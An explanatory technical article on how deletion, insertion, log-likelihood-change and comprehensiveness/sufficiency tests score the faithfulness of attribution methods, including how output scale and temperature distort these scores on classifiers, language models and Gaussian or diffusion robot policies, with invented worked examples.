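# Faithfulness tests for attribution methods: log-likelihood change versus insertion and deletion AUC, and their use on generative robot policies

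## How do deletion and insertion tests score an explanation?

An attribution method scores how much each part of a model's input contributed, as credit or blame, to one output. The parts may be pixels, square patches of an image or words in a sentence, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the input. Some of the dozens of existing methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input value. Others treat the model as a black box, cover up parts of the input and record how the output changes. Different methods often give conflicting scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, so a user who switches methods may well get a different account of what mattered.

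Which account to believe depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with these highlights, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point about images. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a heat map that marks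 the road is correct, but it will score badly against a box that a human annotator drew around the car.

A deletion test checks a heat map without relying on human judgment. The heat map shows which parts of the input supposedly matter most, so the tester removes those parts and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. Real models often violate it, so the numbers below should be read with that in mind.

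Researchers developed these tests on classifiers, and some now run them on generative robot policies. A policy is the component that turns a robot's observations into actions, and a generative policy learns a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which the policy learns from demonstrations that each pair an observation with a chunk of expert actions. The policy is trained to approximate the expert's distribution of chunks given the observation. The two most popular techniques for this are diffusion, which turns random noise into an action by removing the noise step by step, and flow matching, which moves a random sample to an action along a learned vector field. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) describes generative policies as a dominant approach to robotic manipulation because they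 can represent several different ways of doing the same thing. A deletion test on a classifier can track the probability of a class, but a policy that samples continuous movements provides no obvious number to track.

### The two procedures

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, for an image classifier, runs as follows.

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the attribution scores.
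2. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with zeros.
4. Run the model again and record the probability of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until none of the original image remains, then compute the area under the recorded probabilities, plotted against the fraction of pixels removed.

The insertion test starts from an emptied image, restores the pixels from most to least important, and records how the probability recovers. Petsiuk and colleagues empty the image by blurring it heavily, whereas their deletion test replaces pixels with a constant, and the choice of replacement value affects the scores. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve count as good.

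At the start, the tester chooses the class the model predicts, whether or not it is correct, and follows that class to the end, even if the model comes to prefer another. Using the model's own prediction agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against using human-provided correct answers in such a test, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a correct one.

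Removing pixels or tokens in batches reduces the number of model runs. The images in *RISE* are 224 by 224 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 model runs for a single curve. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens per step and stops after 20 steps.

Write h₀ for the score on the first input, h₁ for the score after one step, and so on up to hₙ after n equal steps. The trapezoid rule gives the area under the curve (AUC):

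AUC = (1/n) × (h₀/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2)

Each step contributes a strip of width 1/n whose height is the mean of the scores at its two edges, so h₀ and hₙ get half the weight of the other scores. Some papers, such as *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), instead take the plain mean of h₁ to hₙ. For deletion, this lowers the result by (h₀ − hₙ)/2n. The difference is the same for every ranking of the same input, so it cannot change which explanation scores better, but absolute values from two papers may differ when the number of steps is small.

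### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An image has four patches, A, B, C and D. One attribution method ranks them in that order, and a second ranks them in reverse. The tester deletes one patch at a time and records the probability of the target class.

| Patches deleted | Order A, B, C, D | Order D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
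| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The deletion AUC is (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.30 for the first order and (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.05)/4 = 0.575 for the second. The first ranking scores better, as it should, because removing patch A alone causes more than half of the total drop.

Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1 because the full and empty images are the same for every ranking. The ranking controls how early the drop of 0.8 happens. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the area above the curve and below the starting score equals the starting score minus the deletion AUC. Earlier drops add more to this area. With four steps, it is the sum of the drops weighted by 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in order, divided by four. The first ranking produces drops of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the area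 is (1.75 + 0.5 + 0.15 + 0)/4 = 0.60 and the deletion AUC is 0.9 − 0.60 = 0.30, as before.

If both tests use the same replacement value, the insertion scores can be calculated from the same table. Restoring A to an empty image produces the image with D, C and B missing, which has a probability of 0.3 in the right-hand column. Restoring B as well raises the probability to 0.7, adding C raises it to 0.8, and the full image has a probability of 0.9. The insertion AUC is therefore 0.575 for the first order and 0.30 for the second. In general, insertion in one order passes through the same altered images as deletion in the reverse order. This does not hold in the original *RISE* set-up, where one test fills with zeros and the other with a blur.

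Patch A also shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Removing A from the full image lowers the model's output by 0.5, but adding it to an empty image raises the output by only 0.2. Neither number is A's true importance, because part of its effect depends on its neighbours.

That difference explains much of why deletion and insertion can favour different methods. The deletion test removes the top-ranked parts while nearly everything else is still present, and the insertion test adds them while nearly everything else is missing. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. It also argues that insertion favours spread-out heat maps, which bring in useful secondary information sooner, while deletion favours sharp ones. It uses this to explain why RISE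 does best on insertion and the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper therefore prefers the test that suits its own method, but the mechanism it describes is sound.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) combines the two scores, defining faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the example, the first ranking gets 0.275 and the second gets −0.275. If both tests use the same replacement value, random rankings average zero, because a ranking and its reverse are equally likely and get opposite scores. Neither AUC has this fixed reference point by itself, so a deletion AUC of 0.30 is hard to judge without knowing what a random order would score on the same image.

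### What the curves look like on real models

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with two classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. Their own attribution method, RISE, makes thousands of copies of the image, each with a different random mask, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives every pixel the average class score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. They compared RISE with three other methods. The first slides a window over the image to cover one square region at a time, LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses around one image, and Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network.

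| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column. Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but on deletion, where lower is better, every method scores better on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50 and find this intuitive because it is the better classifier, but their remark is true only for insertion. A model that gives lower class probabilities throughout will have a smaller area under both curves, which alone could produce this pattern regardless of the quality of the heat maps. Comparisons between methods within one column avoid this problem because the model and images are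 the same.

Another reason to read the win with some care is that RISE builds its heat map the same way the tests score it, by masking the image and measuring the class probability. Schinagl and colleagues go further and train a network to produce heat maps that directly minimise the deletion AUC and maximise the insertion AUC. Such a map may well be good, but its score on these two tests is no longer independent evidence of that.

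The recorded score can be something other than a class probability, and whether a high deletion AUC is good depends on which score is plotted. Shanklin and colleagues allow a probability or a logit, the raw number that a classifier computes before turning its outputs into probabilities. For systems that draw boxes around objects, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks how similar the model's detections on the altered image are to the detection being explained. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tracks the flip probability, meaning how often the model's answer changes. Removing important words should cause many flips, so the paper treats a high deletion AUC and a low insertion AUC as good. In robotics, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reruns a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and an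 instruction and outputs robot actions, to the end of the task. Its deletion curve plots the loss in task success, so a larger area is better there too.

### Scores at a fixed cut-off

A full curve is not always necessary. A tester can remove one fixed fraction of the input, say the top quarter, and compare the output before and after. Log-likelihood change is the measure of this kind that matters most for models that generate things. It is the log-likelihood of a fixed output on the full input minus its log-likelihood on the altered input:

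log-likelihood change = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x with the top-ranked fraction replaced)

Here x is the input, y is the fixed output, and p is the probability (or density, for continuous outputs) that the model assigns to y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A drop of 0.69 nats makes the output half as likely, and a drop of 2.3 nats makes it a tenth as likely.

In the four-patch example, deleting the first patch gives log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 nats under the first ranking and log(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 nats under the second. Deleting half the image gives 1.50 and 0.25, and deleting three quarters gives 2.20 and 1.10. Deleting all four patches gives 2.20 under both rankings. A value therefore means little unless the deleted fraction is stated. The measure also ignores order within the deleted set, so ranking A above B gives the same result as ranking B above A if both are deleted.

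The log-likelihood change depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after deletion. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.09 to 0.04 are therefore both changes of 0.81 nats, although the first lowers the probability by 0.5 and the second by 0.05. If deleting patch A had lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.001, the log-likelihood would have fallen by 6.8 nats. This change has no upper limit, whereas a drop in probability can't exceed 1. Whether a larger log-likelihood change means a better explanation depends on the model's output scale, which is how much its scores differ for the same change in behaviour.

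The measure is also difficult to use on robot policies because it needs a likelihood. According to *RoMAN-Flow*, diffusion and flow-matching policies do not provide an exact one without heavy computation.

Language processing has its own pair of fixed-cut-off scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators had marked the rationales, the snippets of text that support the correct answer. To test whether a rationale reflects what a model used, they proposed two measures, both in terms of the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full text:

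comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the rationale should make the model less confident in its prediction. Low sufficiency is good because the rationale alone should be enough to support the prediction. Either value can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale, which is evidence against the explanation. If the rationale is the top two patches of the invented image, the first ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.2, while the second has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.7.

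Most attribution methods score every word but don't select a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues cut the ranking at a fixed length, the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also average over several, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a name from earlier work on image heat maps. AOPC is closely related to deletion AUC, but it averages the drops in the model's score instead of the scores that remain, and in this version most of the cut-offs fall near the start of the curve.

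Their results show why faithfulness needs its own measure. On movie reviews, attention weights (the internal weights by which a network combines its words) matched the human rationales best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, attention again agreed with the annotators far better than gradients did, 0.506 against 0.016, but removing the words with the highest attention barely changed the prediction, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.002. The gradient method's comprehensiveness was only 0.046, and the underlying model was weak. DeYoung and colleagues observe that the differences between orderings become marginal when a model does its task poorly, which is why they report the random baseline.

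Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four input features and a score of 20 on the full input, then compare three explanations by their top two features. One explanation has the best comprehensiveness, 19, because removing its two features leaves almost none of the score. Another has the best sufficiency, 13, because its two features retain the most of the score on their own. The third is worse than both on each measure, but it perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. Shanklin and colleagues attribute these differences to each measure testing a different claim that a user might take the explanation to make: that the prediction depends on these features, that these features are enough for it, or that the scores predict what happens when a feature changes.

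### Two meanings of "magnitude"

Deletion and insertion tests involve two magnitudes. One is the size of the attribution scores, such as whether the method gave patch A a score of 0.9 or 0.3. The other is the size of the change in the model's output, such as whether deleting patch A lowered the probability by 0.5 or by 0.05. A measure can use or discard each of them separately. Deletion and insertion AUC use only the ranking of the attribution scores, but they do use the size of the output change, so the claim people sometimes make that they ignore magnitude is half right.

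| | Keeps the size of the output change | Normalises the output change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the order of the attribution scores | Deletion and insertion AUC; log-likelihood change; comprehensiveness; sufficiency; AOPC | Normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
| Uses the size of the attribution scores | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation; soft normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency |

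The two measures in the bottom row compare attribution scores with changes in the model's output. For infidelity, the tester alters the input at random, adds up the scores of the altered parts, and treats the sum as a prediction of the change in output. Infidelity is the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. Faithfulness correlation uses random subsets of parts and is the Pearson correlation between the sums and the output changes. Multiplying all the output changes by ten would not affect the correlation, so this measure is in the right-hand column.

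Suppose deleting patch A, B, C or D alone lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, respectively. Three attribution methods rank the patches in the same order but give them different scores. The next table shows the results of testing the methods by altering one patch at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Deletion AUC | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
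| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 0.30 | 7.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Deletion AUC cannot distinguish the three methods. The third wrongly attributes nearly all of the output to patch A, but its score is no worse for it. Schinagl and colleagues treat this insensitivity as an advantage because it lets them turn the search for a good heat map into a search for a good ordering. Zhao and Aletras (2023) treat it as a defect in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. They object that comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove the chosen words entirely and so treat them all alike, which means that two methods that pick the same two words with very different scores are rated equally faithful. Their soft versions instead delete part of every word, by setting to zero a random share of the numbers in the vector that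 represents the word in the model. That share grows with the word's attribution score in soft comprehensiveness and shrinks with it in soft sufficiency, so soft sufficiency preserves the most of the highest-scoring words.

Zhao and Aletras also use normalised scores taken from earlier work. These scores belong in the right-hand column. Normalised comprehensiveness divides the drop in probability by the drop from zeroing out the entire input. In the four-patch example the total drop is 0.8, so after one patch the first ranking gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and the second gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.13. The same division can rescale a whole deletion curve, but the standard AUC of Petsiuk and colleagues does not include it.

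Insertion and deletion AUC are therefore ranking-based in the first sense only. They depend on the size of the output change but not on the size of the attribution scores. If a second model gave half the probability at every point of the first deletion curve in the example, its deletion AUC would be 0.15 instead of 0.30, even though the heat map and the order of patch removal were the same.

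## Does a larger drop in log-likelihood mean a better explanation?

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use deletion tests to choose between explanations. For each text, they run several attribution methods, remove the words that each method ranks highest, and keep the explanation whose removed words change the output most. This is reasonable when comparing explanations for the same model and text, but not when comparing different models, because the size of the drop also depends on how narrowly a model concentrates its probability, regardless of the heat map.

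### The drop for a Gaussian policy

The effect is easiest to see in a policy whose action distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and width (standard deviation) σ. Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no formula this simple, and *CUPID* (2025) approximates a diffusion policy's log-likelihood with its denoising loss. For a Gaussian policy and a one-dimensional action a, the log-likelihood is

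log p(a | x) = −(a − μ)² / 2σ² − log(σ√(2π))

Suppose that deleting the top-ranked part of the input moves the mean from μ to μ′ and leaves the width alone. The last term is then the same before and after, so it cancels:

log-likelihood change = ((a − μ′)² − (a − μ)²) / 2σ²

If the action has several dimensions, all with standard deviation σ, the squares become squared distances and the drop in log-likelihood is (‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖²) / 2σ².

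The reference action a is the fixed action whose likelihood the tester tracks. If the tester chooses the policy's own mean, a = μ, the second square is zero and the drop is the squared shift of the mean divided by 2σ². In an invented example, deleting a patch that shows a cup moves the mean by 0.2. With σ = 0.1 the drop is 0.04/0.02 = 2 nats. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 nats. Both policies shift their mean action by the same distance, and the heat map highlights the same cup, but the first drop is 25 times the second.

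The log-likelihood drop is a sensible measure of how far an action distribution moves relative to its usual spread, and by that measure the two policies do behave differently. A shift of 0.2 is two widths for the narrow policy and less than half a width for the broad one. If the robot samples its actions, the bell curves before and after deletion overlap by 32% in the narrow policy and by 84% in the broad one, so an observer would need many more samples to notice that the broad policy had changed. However, some policies don't sample. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes VLAs that execute the most probable action at each step, and two such robots would both move their arms 0.2 further. Even for a policy that samples, the factor of 25 comes from the policy and is not evidence that one explanation is better than the other.

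The drop also depends on the number of outputs, because log-likelihoods of independent dimensions add up. At σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.2 in each of seven dimensions lowers the log-likelihood by 14 nats, compared with 2 nats for a single dimension. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes one component at a time from the record of a language-model agent's work and divides the log-likelihood of the agent's later behaviour by the number of tokens in it. This corrects for length but not for differences in σ. When σ varies between dimensions, those with the smallest σ dominate the sum. For example, if two dimensions with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 each shift by 0.2, the total drop is 2.08 nats, 96% of it from the first.

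Deletion can also change the width. If it grows from σ to σ′, the drop for the policy's own mean becomes

log(σ′/σ) + (μ − μ′)² / 2σ′²

If a policy's width grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the log-likelihood drops by log 5 = 1.61 nats even if the most likely action doesn't change. If the mean also moves by 0.2, the total drop is 1.69 nats, which is less than the 2-nat drop when the mean moves by 0.2 and the width stays at 0.1.

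### Three reasons for a larger drop

The drop in log-likelihood can be larger because the model's distribution is sharper, the model relies more on the input, or the attribution method has ranked the parts better. The table shows each change separately for an invented policy with two input patches. The tester deletes only the top-ranked patch and uses the policy's mean as the reference action.

| Case | σ | Shift from deleting A | Shift from deleting B | Ranked first | Drop (nats) | Drop ÷ average for A and B |
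|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Sharper distribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stronger reliance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Better ranking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Each change multiplies the drop by four, but only the last one improves the explanation. In the other rows, the attribution method still ranks patch B first, although patch A moves the action twice as far.

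The final column divides the drop by the average drop from deleting a random patch. Width and overall reliance scale both numbers equally, so they cancel and the ratio depends only on the ranking. The first three ratios are below 1, which means those rankings are worse than chance, and the raw drops don't show this. To find out whether width or reliance affected the raw drops, the tester needs to measure each separately. The spread of the actions on the full input measures width, and the shift of the mean action, in centimetres or degrees, measures reliance.

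### Sharpness and competence

A policy that fits its training data well usually has a narrow distribution, so output scale is easy to confuse with competence. If E is the mean squared error between a Gaussian policy's means and the demonstrator's actions, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is −E/(2σ²) − log σ plus a constant. This is highest at σ² = E, so a policy that learns its width by maximum likelihood learns a width equal to its typical error. A policy with a typical error of 0.1 learns σ = 0.1, and one with a typical error of 0.5 learns σ = 0.5. For the same shift, the better policy's log-likelihood then drops 25 times as much, so larger drops will correlate with competence.

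The drop still does not measure competence. With the policy's own mean as the reference, the formula contains μ, μ′ and σ but not the correct action, so the policy's error does not affect the drop. A policy that has overfitted a handful of demonstrations may keep σ = 0.1 in a new kitchen where it misses by 0.5, and deleting the cup will still lower the log-likelihood by 2 nats. Conversely, if demonstrators reach for the cup in many different ways, a Gaussian policy that represents them well must have a large σ, so its drops will be small.

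Results from real VLAs suggest that confidence is only loosely related to competence. Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 500 trials per task suite. They measured a policy's confidence as the average probability of the chosen action tokens before the first movement, and compared it with how often the policy completed the task. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups trials with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

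UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the trials on one suite, with a calibration error of 0.162. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.2% of the trials on the hardest suite and had an error of 0.381, but this measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct the error tended to shrink as success rose, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. This evidence is indirect because Zollo and Zemel compared confidence with the outcome of a whole task, whereas σ describes a single action. But a log-likelihood test on a token-based VLA uses the same token probabilities, and their relation to success evidently depends on the architecture.

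### Temperature in classifiers

A classifier's softmax temperature T corresponds to σ² in the Gaussian policy. T divides the logits z in softmax(z/T), and σ² divides the squared distances in the exponent, so lowering either one sharpens its distribution. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) fits T after training by maximising the likelihood of the correct labels.

Changing the temperature does not change a model's decisions. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this with language models that answer yes or no to whether one variable directly causes another. Rescaling the saved logits left every answer unchanged, including the wrong ones. A higher temperature brought Gemma-31B's confidence closer to its accuracy, which suggests that the model had been overconfident, while Qwen2.5-72B changed less.

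The effect on a deletion test is less regular than in the Gaussian case. Suppose a two-class model's preferred class leads the other by 2 logits on the full input.

| Temperature | Drop if the lead falls from 2 to −1 | Drop if the lead falls from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 nats | 0.16 nats |
| 1 | 1.19 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.11 nats | 0.11 nats |

If deletion changes the model's decision, sharpening the model increases the drop without limit, as it does for the Gaussian policy. If the decision stays the same, sharpening eventually reduces the drop, because both probabilities approach 1. Multiplying every drop by the same constant therefore cannot correct for temperature.

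### Whose action should the test track?

The calculations so far used the policy's own action as the reference. Recorded demonstrations offer an alternative, the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation, and it can reverse the result. Let the demonstrator's action be 0.5, the policy's mean 0, the mean after deletion 0.2, and σ = 0.1. The log-likelihood change is

(0.3² − 0.5²) / 0.02 = −8 nats

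Deletion has raised the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's action by 8 nats. With the policy's own mean as the reference, the same deletion lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats. Expanding the squares shows where the difference comes from:

log-likelihood change = (μ − μ′)² / 2σ² + (a − μ)(μ − μ′) / σ²

The first term is the 2 nats from before and depends only on how far the policy moved. The second depends on whether the policy moved towards the demonstrator's action or away from it, and here it is −10. If the demonstrator's action had been −0.5, with the same policy and heat map, the second term would have been +10 and the total 12 nats.

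A faithfulness test that uses the demonstrator's action can therefore penalize a correct explanation. An attribution method that picks out the patch with the most influence on the policy scores −8, while one that picks out a patch the policy ignores scores 0. The negative score is still useful for debugging the policy, because it means the cup patch was pulling the prediction away from the demonstrator's action. But the score measures which parts of the input help the policy imitate the demonstrator, and a tester who wants to know what the policy relied on should use the policy's own action. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-provided labels leads to the same choice.

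In text classification, it may matter little whether explanations are scored against the model's own predictions or the correct labels. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried both and found comparable results. Their classifiers had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) between 73 and 94, so the predictions usually matched the labels. A robot policy's continuous actions, however, almost never match the demonstrator's exactly.

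A single action sampled from the policy can also give a misleading result. For the narrow policy, the drop for a sampled action has a mean and a standard deviation of 2 nats, so about 16% of samples would give a negative drop. Averaging over many samples solves this, and the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The tester has to keep the chosen action fixed across deletions. If the tester used the policy's new mean as the reference after each deletion, the Gaussian policy would score 0 every time, because the peak of a bell curve has the same height wherever the curve is centered.

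### The same rationales in different models

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran something close to an experiment that holds the explanation fixed and changes the model. They took the rationales that human annotators marked in six text datasets and computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for text) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They counted negative differences as zero and subtracted the sufficiency difference from 1, so that a high value is good.

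RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5, and very low for the two simpler models. A difference in output scale would produce both results. If a model's probabilities change more when words are removed, removing the rationale lowers the predicted probability more, which improves comprehensiveness, but so does removing everything else, which worsens sufficiency.

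Carton and colleagues measure this scale with the null difference, which is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability on an empty text. It depends on the balance of classes in the data, the model's learned bias towards one class and the calibration of its probabilities. For RoBERTa it also varied strongly between the classes of a single dataset. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, the model predicts "no attack" when it gets no text. The annotators had nothing to highlight in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The empty rationale still received a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the model's default answer was already right.

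Their remedy is to divide by the null difference, which gives the normalised comprehensiveness that Zhao and Aletras later adopted. The matching formula for sufficiency is

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(full text) − p(rationale alone)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text))

Carton and colleagues clip both results to lie between 0 and 1. In the four-patch image from the previous section, where the total drop was 0.8, the rationale made up of patches A and B scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.88 for comprehensiveness and 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 for sufficiency. Halving all of the model's probabilities leaves both scores unchanged. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) later proposed normalising AOPC for the same reason.

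Normalisation resolved some of the puzzles in their data. Normalised sufficiency for the "no attack" class was low, so those rationales were barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness had been higher for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation evened out this gap, so a bias in the model probably caused it. A similar gap remained on movie reviews and on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset.

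Normalisation has limits, though, because dividing by a small null difference inflates the score. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review snippets, logistic regression often gave probabilities of only 0.5 to 0.7, and Carton and colleagues attribute its very high normalised scores to this. Normalisation also doesn't remove the effect of temperature. It fixes the two ends of the scale, but changing the temperature still moves the points between them. For the invented classifier whose lead falls from 2 to 1 when the rationale is removed, if the lead is 0 on an empty input, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.47 at temperature 2, 0.39 at temperature 1 and 0.21 at temperature 0.5.

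The scores also change during training, even though the human rationales stay the same. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating afterwards, most visibly in sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, the best comprehensiveness did not coincide with the best accuracy. Carton and colleagues describe most of these fluctuations as modest but warn that they could decide a close comparison between models or explanation methods. They also varied the strength of regularisation in logistic regression on MultiRC, and the rationales' scores rose although the model never performed better than trivially, which is direct evidence against reading these scores as a measure of the model's competence.

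### Other differences between models

Models can be hard to compare even when output scale doesn't affect the score. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) applied one attribution method to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They masked words from most to least important and recorded the share they had to mask before the predicted class changed. Temperature can't affect this share, and a smaller share gives a higher fidelity score. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, the models were about equally good at the task, with F1 scores of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa, but fidelity was 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa.

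This is because RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments, no matter how many words were removed, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's stability is arguably the better behaviour. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores are meaningful for judging explanations of the same model but not for ranking models by interpretability.

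Later work has still used Carton and colleagues' normalisation to compare models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) applied it to two multilingual and ten single-language models on 15 tasks, then divided each score by the score of a random ranking, as in the last column of the two-patch table, so a result above 1 is better than random. On French tasks, comprehensiveness was 1.510 for a French RoBERTa and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, although the multilingual model was more accurate (0.851 against 0.822). The order was reversed for BERT, with 1.057 for the French model and 1.259 for the multilingual one. With soft comprehensiveness, which deletes part of every word, the two RoBERTa models scored almost the same, 1.095 and 1.099.

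Zhao and Aletras suggest that the disparities arise from how the models split words into tokens. If so, the normalised scores still reflect this difference between models as well as the quality of the explanations, even after two corrections. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a related normalisation to models that generate text about images. It tracks the likelihood of the model's original answer, averaged over the answer's length, and rescales the curve so that the full input scores 1 and the fully altered input scores 0.

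### What a raw drop is good for

For one fixed model and input, the Gaussian policy's factor of 1/(2σ²) is the same for every attribution method, so the method that finds the more influential part gets the larger drop. The selection rule of Chrysostomou and Aletras makes sense in this setting. They chose among six attribution methods separately for each text, and on all four of their datasets the selected rationales were more comprehensive than those of any single method. This was nearly guaranteed, because they selected for the change in output after removing the rationale. The selected rationales were also significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons, which is better evidence because they did not use the model's output on the rationale alone to make the selection.

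Even on one model, a fair comparison requires every method to delete the same amount of text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency can break this condition because they use the attribution scores to decide how much of the text to keep. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and may look better for that reason alone. The paper raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words.

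Averaging over inputs reintroduces the scale problem, because a policy's action distribution may be narrower for some inputs than for others. For example, a policy might have σ = 0.5 on nine inputs and σ = 0.1 on a tenth. On each of the nine broad inputs, method 1 finds a patch that shifts the mean by 0.2, and method 2 finds one that shifts it by 0.1. On the narrow input, method 1's patch shifts the mean by 0.1 and method 2's by 0.2. Method 1 is better on nine of the ten inputs, but its average drop is 0.12 nats and method 2's is 0.22, because the difference on the narrow input outweighs the differences on the other nine. Counting how often each method has the larger drop avoids this, as does dividing each drop by a random baseline for the same input before averaging.

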